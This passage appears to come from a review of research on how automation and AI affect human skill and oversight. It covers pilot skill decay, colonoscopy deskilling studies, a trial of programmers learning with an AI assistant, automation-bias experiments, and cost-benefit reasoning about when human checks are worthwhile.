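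Each pilot took the test only once, so the study cannot show how much skill anyone had lost. Some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Handling and navigation are also different tasks, so their error counts are not directly comparable. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that provides better evidence of decay. Researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

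Bainbridge expected fine control in particular to fade. These results suggest that pilots who once learned it thoroughly keep much of it, and that diagnosis and planning skills are more likely to fade.

### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, into the Atlantic also began with false airspeed readings. According to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigators, the autopilot disconnected and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft entered a stall, which the crew never recognised.

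The crew flew badly by hand, but the BEA also found that the co-pilots had not been trained in manual handling at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. They therefore could not have lost those skills through disuse. In this respect, the crash is closer to never-skilling than to skill loss, although it resulted from a gap in training as well as from the automation.

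Asiana flight 214, the Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco in 2013, is equally hard to classify. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the pilot had to judge the descent by eye. He was an experienced captain but still training on the 777. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent and failing to monitor the aircraft's speed. Its list of contributing factors included the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches, the complexity of the automation, and fatigue.

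Both reports show that a crew could not do by hand what the situation required. They can't establish that the pilots' skills had faded, because that would require knowing how well the same pilots would have flown ten years earlier or after a career with less automation.

### Rules on practice

Regulators have responded by asking for more practice. The FAA urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Since 2019, it has required US airline pilots to train in simulators for full stalls and for manual flight with unreliable airspeed. In its 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path, the FAA asks airlines to adopt policies that give pilots regular opportunities to fly manually.

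Older rules treated some skills as fading faster than others. Casner and colleagues note that a US pilot was allowed to fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but the limit was six months for flying on instruments, which is more mentally demanding.

Casner and colleagues' results suggest that turning off the autopilot is not enough to maintain pilots' mental skills. If the flight director stays on, pilots follow its commands and get little practice at reading the instruments for themselves. Steering by hand also gives them no practice at navigating or finding faults if the computer still does both. The researchers recommend practicing these skills separately, perhaps on an inexpensive computer-based simulator. They also suggest that pilots follow the automation more actively, though they question how well people can keep their attention on a system that seldom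 fails.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the camera's video and marks suspicious spots. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

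Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared roughly three months before the AI was introduced with three months after.

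| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be chance alone. It remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

But the last row is puzzling, because doctors in Poland found adenomas in fewer patients with AI than they had before it arrived. In randomised trials, AI has raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average, so their rate should have risen if nothing else had changed. Perhaps they had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

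Differences between the patients may help explain the result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so they could not fully adjust for changes in who was examined. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, suggests seasonal effects and longer-term trends as other possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against blaming AI alone.

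The fall was also concentrated among doctors who had started with higher rates. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The centre with the highest rate before AI had the largest drop. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good period to be followed by a more ordinary one. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

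Even if AI did cause the fall, forgetting would be an odd explanation, because these doctors had been in practice for 28 years on average and still did almost half their examinations without AI. The research on skill retention gives no reason to expect people who are still practising to lose a fifth of their performance in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they had AI help. If so, the doctors were searching less carefully, which would harm patients just as much as a lost skill but might be easier to reverse.

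A Norwegian trial weakly supports this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

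| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but showed no clear sign of keeping the gain.

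Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI only on some days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore fade once the AI is gone. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. It also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, and much of AI's benefit comes from finding small growths. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary progress over more than a year could have hidden some harm. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

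In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, doctors worked both with and without it. Their unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over three years, and the patients examined with AI may have differed from those examined without it. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers attribute this difference to unmeasured differences between the groups, because such large growths are easy to see with or without AI. They found no evidence of deskilling but still urge caution.

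The three studies leave it uncertain whether using AI makes experienced doctors worse at detection when they work without it. All three concern possible changes in skills that doctors already had or were building, and none compares doctors who trained with AI to doctors who trained without it.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They report that doctors trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, the opposite of never-skilling. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so a few naturally talented trainees could account for the result.

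There is much more evidence on how doctors perform while they have the AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received the devices and fell slightly at the others. An accompanying editorial warned that trainees could come to rely on the devices, and that their lack of skill could stay hidden until someone took the AI away. A hospital that tracks detection only when doctors use the AI would not notice that lack of skill.

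### Learning to program with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial on learning run by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Fifty-two software engineers, most of them early in their careers, worked on programming tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without it.

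Engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and those who had worked alone scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. The time saved was small partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

Scores varied with how people used the AI. Those who had it write the code, or who kept asking it to fix their errors, generally scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain the code it had written, or who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, generally scored 65% or more. People who asked only about concepts were also among the fastest.

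Random assignment makes this good evidence that access to AI reduced learning in that session. It is weaker evidence about how different ways of using AI affect learning, because the engineers chose how to use it and only a handful followed each pattern. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

The trial measured a failure to acquire a skill, which is the first step towards never-skilling, rather than the loss of a skill engineers already had. The quiz came straight after the task, so it cannot show what engineers would know after a year of work, when some might have gone back and learned what they had skipped.

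### The accountants whose software disappeared

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, accountants found they could no longer do some routine parts of this work. They had come to trust the program and pay less attention to how it reached its results, and they had little reason to keep up their own knowledge of the work. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was in use.

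This case is closer to Bainbridge's prediction than the colonoscopy evidence is, because the accountants had gone years without doing the work themselves. But it is a study of one firm that relies largely on interviews, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. Any who joined later may never have learned the work, and it is hard to tell them from colleagues who forgot it when the interviews describe the whole team's difficulties.

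### When AI teaches the work

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-service staff whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers, based on patterns in how the most effective staff worked. With it, staff resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the newest and least skilled gained the most.

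During the assistant's occasional outages, staff who had used it still handled conversations faster than they did before they had it. The effect was larger for those who had used it longer and had followed its suggestions more closely. If they had only been copying its replies, their performance should have returned to its earlier level.

Outages are a useful test because staff did not choose when they happened. But these results measure speed more directly than understanding, and staff may also have improved through ordinary experience. An important difference from the accountants' job is that these staff kept doing the whole task, whereas the accounting software did its part of the work out of sight. Staff read each suggestion, decided whether to use it, and saw how the customer responded. They also saw many examples of how good colleagues did the job.

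The programmers who asked for explanations and the pilots who kept thinking about the flight also stayed involved in the reasoning. None of these studies randomly assigned people to be more or less involved, so together they suggest, but don't establish, that involvement was the cause.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Some skills are not worth keeping. If a machine does a task better and is always available, time spent practising the old method could be better used. Few people now need to do long division quickly on paper, and an airline might reasonably say the same of navigating by radio beacon.

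Even a skill that people occasionally need may be worth giving up. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients, and that AI raises this to 32% but lowers their unaided rate to 22%. If the AI is available for nine patients in ten, doctors will find adenomas in 31% overall. They will do worse than before only if the AI is unavailable for more than 40% of patients. A hospital could also postpone an examination until the AI was working again.

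This reasoning works for colonoscopy because the harm from one unaided examination is limited and the examination can usually wait. It works less well for pilots, who cannot postpone a landing for long and may need the skill only on the one flight where safety depends on it.

The old skill may also support other abilities that people still need. A pilot who no longer navigates by beacon may lose the habit of tracking the aircraft's position, which also helps pilots notice mistakes in the computer's route. The engineers in Anthropic's trial did worst at finding errors, an ability that people who supervise AI-written code need more as they write less code themselves.

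Tatel's finding that people improve quickly after a poor first attempt suggests that experienced staff could recover an old skill fairly soon if they had some warning. Employees who never learned the skill would need full training, and by then the firm might have nobody left to teach them.

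## Why people accept wrong advice from machines

An accountant who has forgotten how to value a building can't easily tell when the software has valued it wrongly. But people also accept wrong advice from machines when they have the skill and evidence to reject it. They may trust the machine too much, want to save effort, or be paying attention to something else. These causes need different remedies, since better information about a machine's error rate could correct a false belief but would not help someone who is too busy to look.

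### Attention on other tasks

The founding experiments on complacency suggest that it is a problem of attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a computer flight simulation in half-hour sessions. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks to keep the levels right. Meanwhile, an automatic system monitored four gauges and corrected faults. When it missed one, the participant had to notice the gauge and press a key.

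An early report on this research, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the procedure with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half of the participants, the system caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9. From the second block onwards, people with the steady system caught a smaller share of the faults it missed than people with the alternating system, who were catching more than 80% after the fourth block.

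People whose system always caught 9 of 16 faults did no better than people whose system always caught 14. Justified trust can't explain this, because a system that misses 7 of 16 faults does not deserve much trust. The researchers suggested that people form a view of a machine early and stop revising it if the machine's behaviour never changes. The simulation may have made this easier, because a missed fault corrected itself after ten seconds and so had little visible consequence.

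When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected the failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. They could evidently see the faults and knew what to do about them, so the poor detection depended on their having other work to do.

The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automatic, but also warned them that the system was not completely reliable. People who rarely looked at the gauges were partly doing as they were told, and Moray and Inagaki's objection applies, since nobody had worked out how often they should have looked. But the instructions can't explain why people with the alternating system did better, because both groups received them.

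### Missed events and wrong instructions

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) used a simulated flight task to study two kinds of error people make when relying on a machine. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

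Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment in which eighty students tracked a target, watched gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

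Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed, on average, 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Yet the aid improved their overall score because it helped on the many events it handled correctly.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
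| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that the aid handled wrongly | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events, but on average they guessed 81%. They still followed wrong instructions from it, even though they could have seen the mistake by glancing at an accurate gauge.

Differences between students are harder to interpret. Those who said the aid let them hand off responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and commission errors (0.66). Those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (−0.44). Doubt may have made these students more careful, or they may have counted more wrong instructions because they caught more.

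Skitka then tested whether people fail to look at the other evidence or look at it and believe the machine anyway. Seventy students read a scenario in which an aircraft's computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They also read how reliable each source was, then chose which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Another 69 students, who read a similar scenario about a car, also showed no overall preference.

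Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they do not check them. The scenarios only partly support this, because the students saw both sources, were told how reliable each was and had nothing else to do. The results show that people can weigh a machine's advice fairly under those conditions, which a busy cockpit does not provide.

In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, neither an instruction to verify every message nor the word "Verify" on the screen significantly reduced either kind of error. Adding a second crew member did not help either. The pairs shared one display, whereas the EU AI Act usually requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, so the result is weak evidence against that rule.

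### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) names the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge as a probable cause, along with failings by the cruise line.

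After the ship lost its satellite signal, its navigation system could only estimate the position. According to the NTSB, the autopilot's programming did not let it detect this change, so it stopped correcting for wind, current and sea. An east-northeasterly wind then helped push the ship off its track. The electronic chart showed the same wrong position, so comparing it with the autopilot would not have revealed the error. To find it, the officers needed information that did not depend on the failed signal.

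The ship had a depth alarm, but Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that nobody had reset it from 0 to 3 metres on leaving Bermuda. At 3 metres, it would have sounded over two other shoals before the ship reached the one it hit. The NTSB also found that lookouts had reported high red lights, and blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

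The officers' main mistake was an error of omission, since the system gave no prominent warning and they did not find the problem themselves. Overbelief is a more plausible explanation here than in Skitka's experiment, where students knew that the aid made mistakes. An officer whose chart has always been right has good reason to trust it. The second officer's response to the lookouts also suggests overbelief, because their reports were evidence that something was wrong and the officer still did not act. But we can't fully separate overbelief from inattention in this accident, because a distracted officer might also acknowledge a report without considering what it means.

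### The effort of correcting a machine

For the experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors. To vary the effort of disagreeing with the machine, they had some participants only mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to type in the correct value.

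People who had to type in the value made fewer corrections and missed more errors. But they rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). In signal detection terms, the extra work gave them a stricter criterion for reporting an error, so they accepted more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

Participants missed errors partly because they didn't know enough to recognise them, which trying harder would not fix. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, although at 75 pence it was small.

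Attitudes to AI also mattered. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered questions about them a week before the task, those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate. The sceptics rejected more correct suggestions, but this had little effect on their accuracy because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong. If the AI had been wrong only one time in twenty, the same suspicion might have lowered their accuracy.

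Time pressure, like effort, can make people rely more on a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, suggests that this happens because time pressure leaves them with less mental capacity. The study found that medical professionals could not fully disregard poor suggestions even when they probably recognised that the AI had become less reliable. More experienced professionals relied on the AI less, which protected them from some bad advice but could also lead them to ignore good advice.

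Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) and collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported thinking less critically about it, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported thinking more critically.

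These are self-reports, so they don't show whether the confident workers missed more errors. Thinking less may also be sensible for an easy task that the AI does well. And people can be wrong about how they use machines. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. Yet the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

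### Doctors and wrong AI advice

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran before language models were common in medicine. They tested how 27 radiologists responded to wrong advice on mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. The radiologists rated each image on a standard scale after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

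| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the images with bad suggestions. But these figures compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap could be due to good suggestions improving accuracy. The AI was also simulated, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to supposed AI advice than of how often a real product misleads them.

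Randomised trials have since tested advice from real language models, to which the researchers added errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

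Doctors who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. Using the AI was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of doctors in each group used it.

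The trial shows that even doctors trained to question AI advice do worse with bad advice than with good advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with none. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, which fits the explanation based on effort.

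A second Pakistani trial tested a way to direct doctors' attention to doubtful answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

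This suggests that doctors can reject more bad advice if they know where to look. But the traffic light also gave doctors a second opinion from three other models, so they could have improved by trusting that opinion without examining the case any more carefully. Both trials made half of the AI's answers wrong, so neither can show how doctors behave when errors are rare. The experiments on complacency suggest that doctors would then check less.

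### Measuring appropriate reliance

Average accuracy can rise even while people accept more bad advice. To separate the two, researchers record a person's answer before and after they see the machine's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two rates that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed:

- The adoption rate covers cases in which the person was initially wrong and the machine was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the machine's answer.
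- The resistance rate covers cases in which the person was initially right and the machine was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Perfectly appropriate reliance would score 100% for both adoption and resistance. Someone who always follows the machine scores 100% for adoption and 0% for resistance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. A person who switches to the machine's answer at random in 60% of disagreements will score about 60% for adoption and 40% for resistance. These last three strategies ignore whether the advice is good, so their two rates add up to about 100%. A higher total shows that a person can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

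Chanda and colleagues tested 46 doctors from 21 countries on questions about skin disease. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. After giving an answer, the doctor saw the answer from CORA, an assistant built on a language model, along with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The doctor rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer. The researchers did not plant CORA's errors, and they did not tell the doctors that some of its answers were wrong.

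The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice. They adopted 64.3% of the correct advice they needed and resisted 64.6% of the wrong advice that could have misled them. They could partly distinguish good advice from bad, since these rates total about 129%, and would total 100% if the doctors had been equally likely to accept either kind. But both rates depended heavily on whether the doctor thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

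| Situation | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Every doctor had to read and rate the citations, so failure to look at them can't explain these errors. When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look well founded even when the passage lacks the fact that would establish the answer. The doctors placed too much trust in the particular answer, not in the machine's general reliability.

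The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Doctors also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some who found the answer persuasive may have judged the citations more generously.

These rates are also hard to measure at work, where people often see the machine's answer before forming their own. Asking people to answer first may change how much they rely on the machine. Older laboratory experiments that showed people the machine's advice only after they had answered often found that they ignored good advice.

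### Rejecting good advice

Underreliance led the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study to miss more correct answers than overreliance did. They failed to adopt CORA's correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases they had got wrong, but gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one in only 17 cases. CORA was right in about 87.5% of decisions, so the doctors would have beaten their own 82.6% by always following it. These counts do not show which mistake is worse, since some wrong diagnoses may harm a patient more than others.

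*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, found a similar loss. Some of its 50 doctors had access to a language model, and the others had only conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, yet the model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who used conventional resources. Some doctors may have rejected good answers, and others may not have known how to get them.

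People may also abandon a machine after seeing it fail. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), cited by Beck and colleagues, found that people became more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when it outperformed humans. A person who sees one bad forecast may go back to their own judgement, even when it produces more bad forecasts than the algorithm does.

Beck and colleagues did not find this reaction in their experiment. The first three suggestions were all wrong for some participants and all right for others, but this made no clear difference to how people treated the next seven. One possible reason is that participants could check every suggestion against a table. Nobody can check a forecast in advance, so people have to judge the algorithm by its record, and a visible error may strongly affect their judgment.

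False alarms are a more common reason for rejecting a machine's advice. When danger is rare, even an accurate system may give ten false alarms for every real one, and operators learn to ignore them. Responding to every alarm is still worthwhile if the harm prevented by responding to the real one outweighs the burden of all eleven responses. This is easily true when the response is to look at a gauge, but may not be when it is to evacuate a building.

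Designers can therefore make an alarm more useful by making it less sensitive. Suppose 100,000 checks include 100 real dangers, and a sensitive alarm detects 99 of them but also gives 999 false alarms. A stricter setting might detect only 90 of the dangers but give only about 100 false alarms. If operators respond to half of the alarms under the sensitive setting, they will deal with about 50 dangers. If they respond to 95% under the stricter one, they will deal with about 86.

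### When a check is worth its cost

A more accurate machine can improve results even if people catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose staff at an insurer review a program's decisions on 1,000 claims. The insurer then switches to a more accurate program, and staff check its decisions less carefully.

| | Older program | Newer program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions by the program | 100 | 30 |
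| Share that staff catch | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 40 | 24 |
| Accuracy after review | 96.0% | 97.6% |

Accuracy rises even though staff now catch only 20% of the errors. If they still caught 60%, 12 wrong decisions would remain instead of 24. An insurer that looked only at overall accuracy might not notice that its reviewers had become less effective.

But checking less may be the right response. Suppose a thorough check costs £2 in staff time and finds 60% of errors. Checking all 1,000 claims costs £2,000 and catches 60 of the older program's errors, at £33 each, but only 18 of the newer program's, at £111 each. In general, a check is worthwhile when it costs less than the loss an error would cause, multiplied by the chance that the machine is wrong and the chance that the check will catch the error. This assumes that staff never change a correct decision to a wrong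 one. If they sometimes do, checking is less worthwhile.

If a wrong decision costs £50, thorough checks of every claim make sense with the older program but not the newer one. If it costs £500, such checks make sense with both, and staff who catch only 20% of the errors are relying on the program too much. The share of errors that people catch is therefore not enough on its own to show overreliance.

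The insurer can do better if it knows which claims the program often gets wrong. Suppose 20 of the newer program's 30 errors occur in 100 unusual claims. Checking those claims thoroughly would catch 12 errors at a cost of about £17 per error caught, while checking the other 900 would catch 6 at £300 each. If a wrong decision costs £100, staff should check the unusual claims carefully and leave the rest to the program.

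This calculation counts every loss, whoever bears it. An employee who skips a check saves a few minutes, but the claimant may bear the loss if the decision is wrong. An employee who weighs only their own time against their own risk of blame will check less often than the claimant would want, even if the employee correctly estimates how often the program fails.

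## Whether more automation leaves people less aware and slower to recover

An insurance reviewer who skips a check may miss one wrong decision, but an operator who stops following a running process may also be unready to take control, because the right next step depends on what has happened so far. Endsley and others expect this problem to grow as machines take over more of a task. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who studies automation, calls the trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance when automation fails the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. To test for this effect, researchers have to find out what operators know before a failure and how well they cope afterwards.

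### Measuring awareness

In the best-known test of awareness, the experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the screens, questions the operator and compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) describes the test's use with drivers. The experimenter might ask how fast the car is going, whether the lorry ahead is getting closer, and whether there will soon be room to change lanes. These questions cover perception, understanding and prediction.

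The test relies on memory, though. An operator who knows which gauge to check, but has not memorised the reading, will score badly. Some researchers therefore leave the screens on while they ask questions. Others track eye movements, or infer awareness from how people respond to a sudden hazard. Using that inferred awareness to explain the same response would be circular, as Flach warned.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people an expert system, a program that offers advice, for a navigation task. When the program failed, low awareness went together with slower decisions. Awareness was lower when the program had been doing more of the work, although workload did not measurably change. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had switched from working through the problem to passively receiving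 an answer, which could lower their awareness without leaving them bored or idle.

A later experiment fits this pattern less well. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared many ways of sharing a control task between a person and a computer. When other researchers ranked these from least to most automated, awareness and workload both tended to rise with automation, but recovery after a failure was almost unrelated to the level of automation.

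### Combining 18 experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to look for the overall pattern. Few of the papers reported effect sizes in a form that could be pooled, so the team used ranks. They gave manual work a rank of 0 and numbered the other conditions upwards from the least automated. They then ranked the results, treating any two conditions as tied unless their results differed by a statistically significant amount.

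Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, and people perform significantly better with high automation than with either of the others. Performance is better with more automation in two of the three pairs, and the third is a tie. Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, is then 0.82. It would be 1 if performance were better with more automation in all three pairs, and −1 if it were worse in all three. The method ignores the size of a difference, so a significant delay of one second counts as much as a significant delay of one minute.

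| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | One-tailed p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

More automation clearly went with better routine performance. The evidence of harm is weaker, with one-tailed p-values of about 0.03 and 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no relationship, and a one-tailed test counts only results in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which also allows for the possibility that automation helps, would double these values to about 0.06 and 0.10, and neither would meet the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiments also had mixed results for awareness, which fell with automation in five, rose in two and did not change in four.

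The team defined awareness broadly, using both answers to questions and errors such as following wrong advice. They reasoned that someone who followed wrong advice could not have known the machine was mistaken. Counting these errors partly builds the expected result into the measure, since people can only follow wrong advice if the machine gives advice.

The harm seemed greatest when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. A plausible reason is that people remember a situation better when they have had to decide how to respond to it. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual control, and both came from the same research group. The boundary is therefore a good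 hypothesis for designers to test, but it has not yet been established.

### When the trade-off is worth making

Even if the trade-off is real, more automation may be the better choice. Suppose a chemical plant can buy software that diagnoses faults, or a fuller version that also chooses the response. The fuller version saves an extra £40 on every normal batch. When the software fails, the operator has to take over. The plant then loses £20,000 on the batch with the diagnostic version and £80,000 with the fuller one, because the operator takes longer to work out what is happening when using the fuller version.

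Each failure therefore costs £60,000 more with the fuller version. If both versions fail equally often, the fuller one pays for itself when it fails less than about once in 1,500 batches. In general, extra automation is worthwhile when the probability of failure is below *b*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the extra benefit when it works and *c* is the extra loss when it fails.

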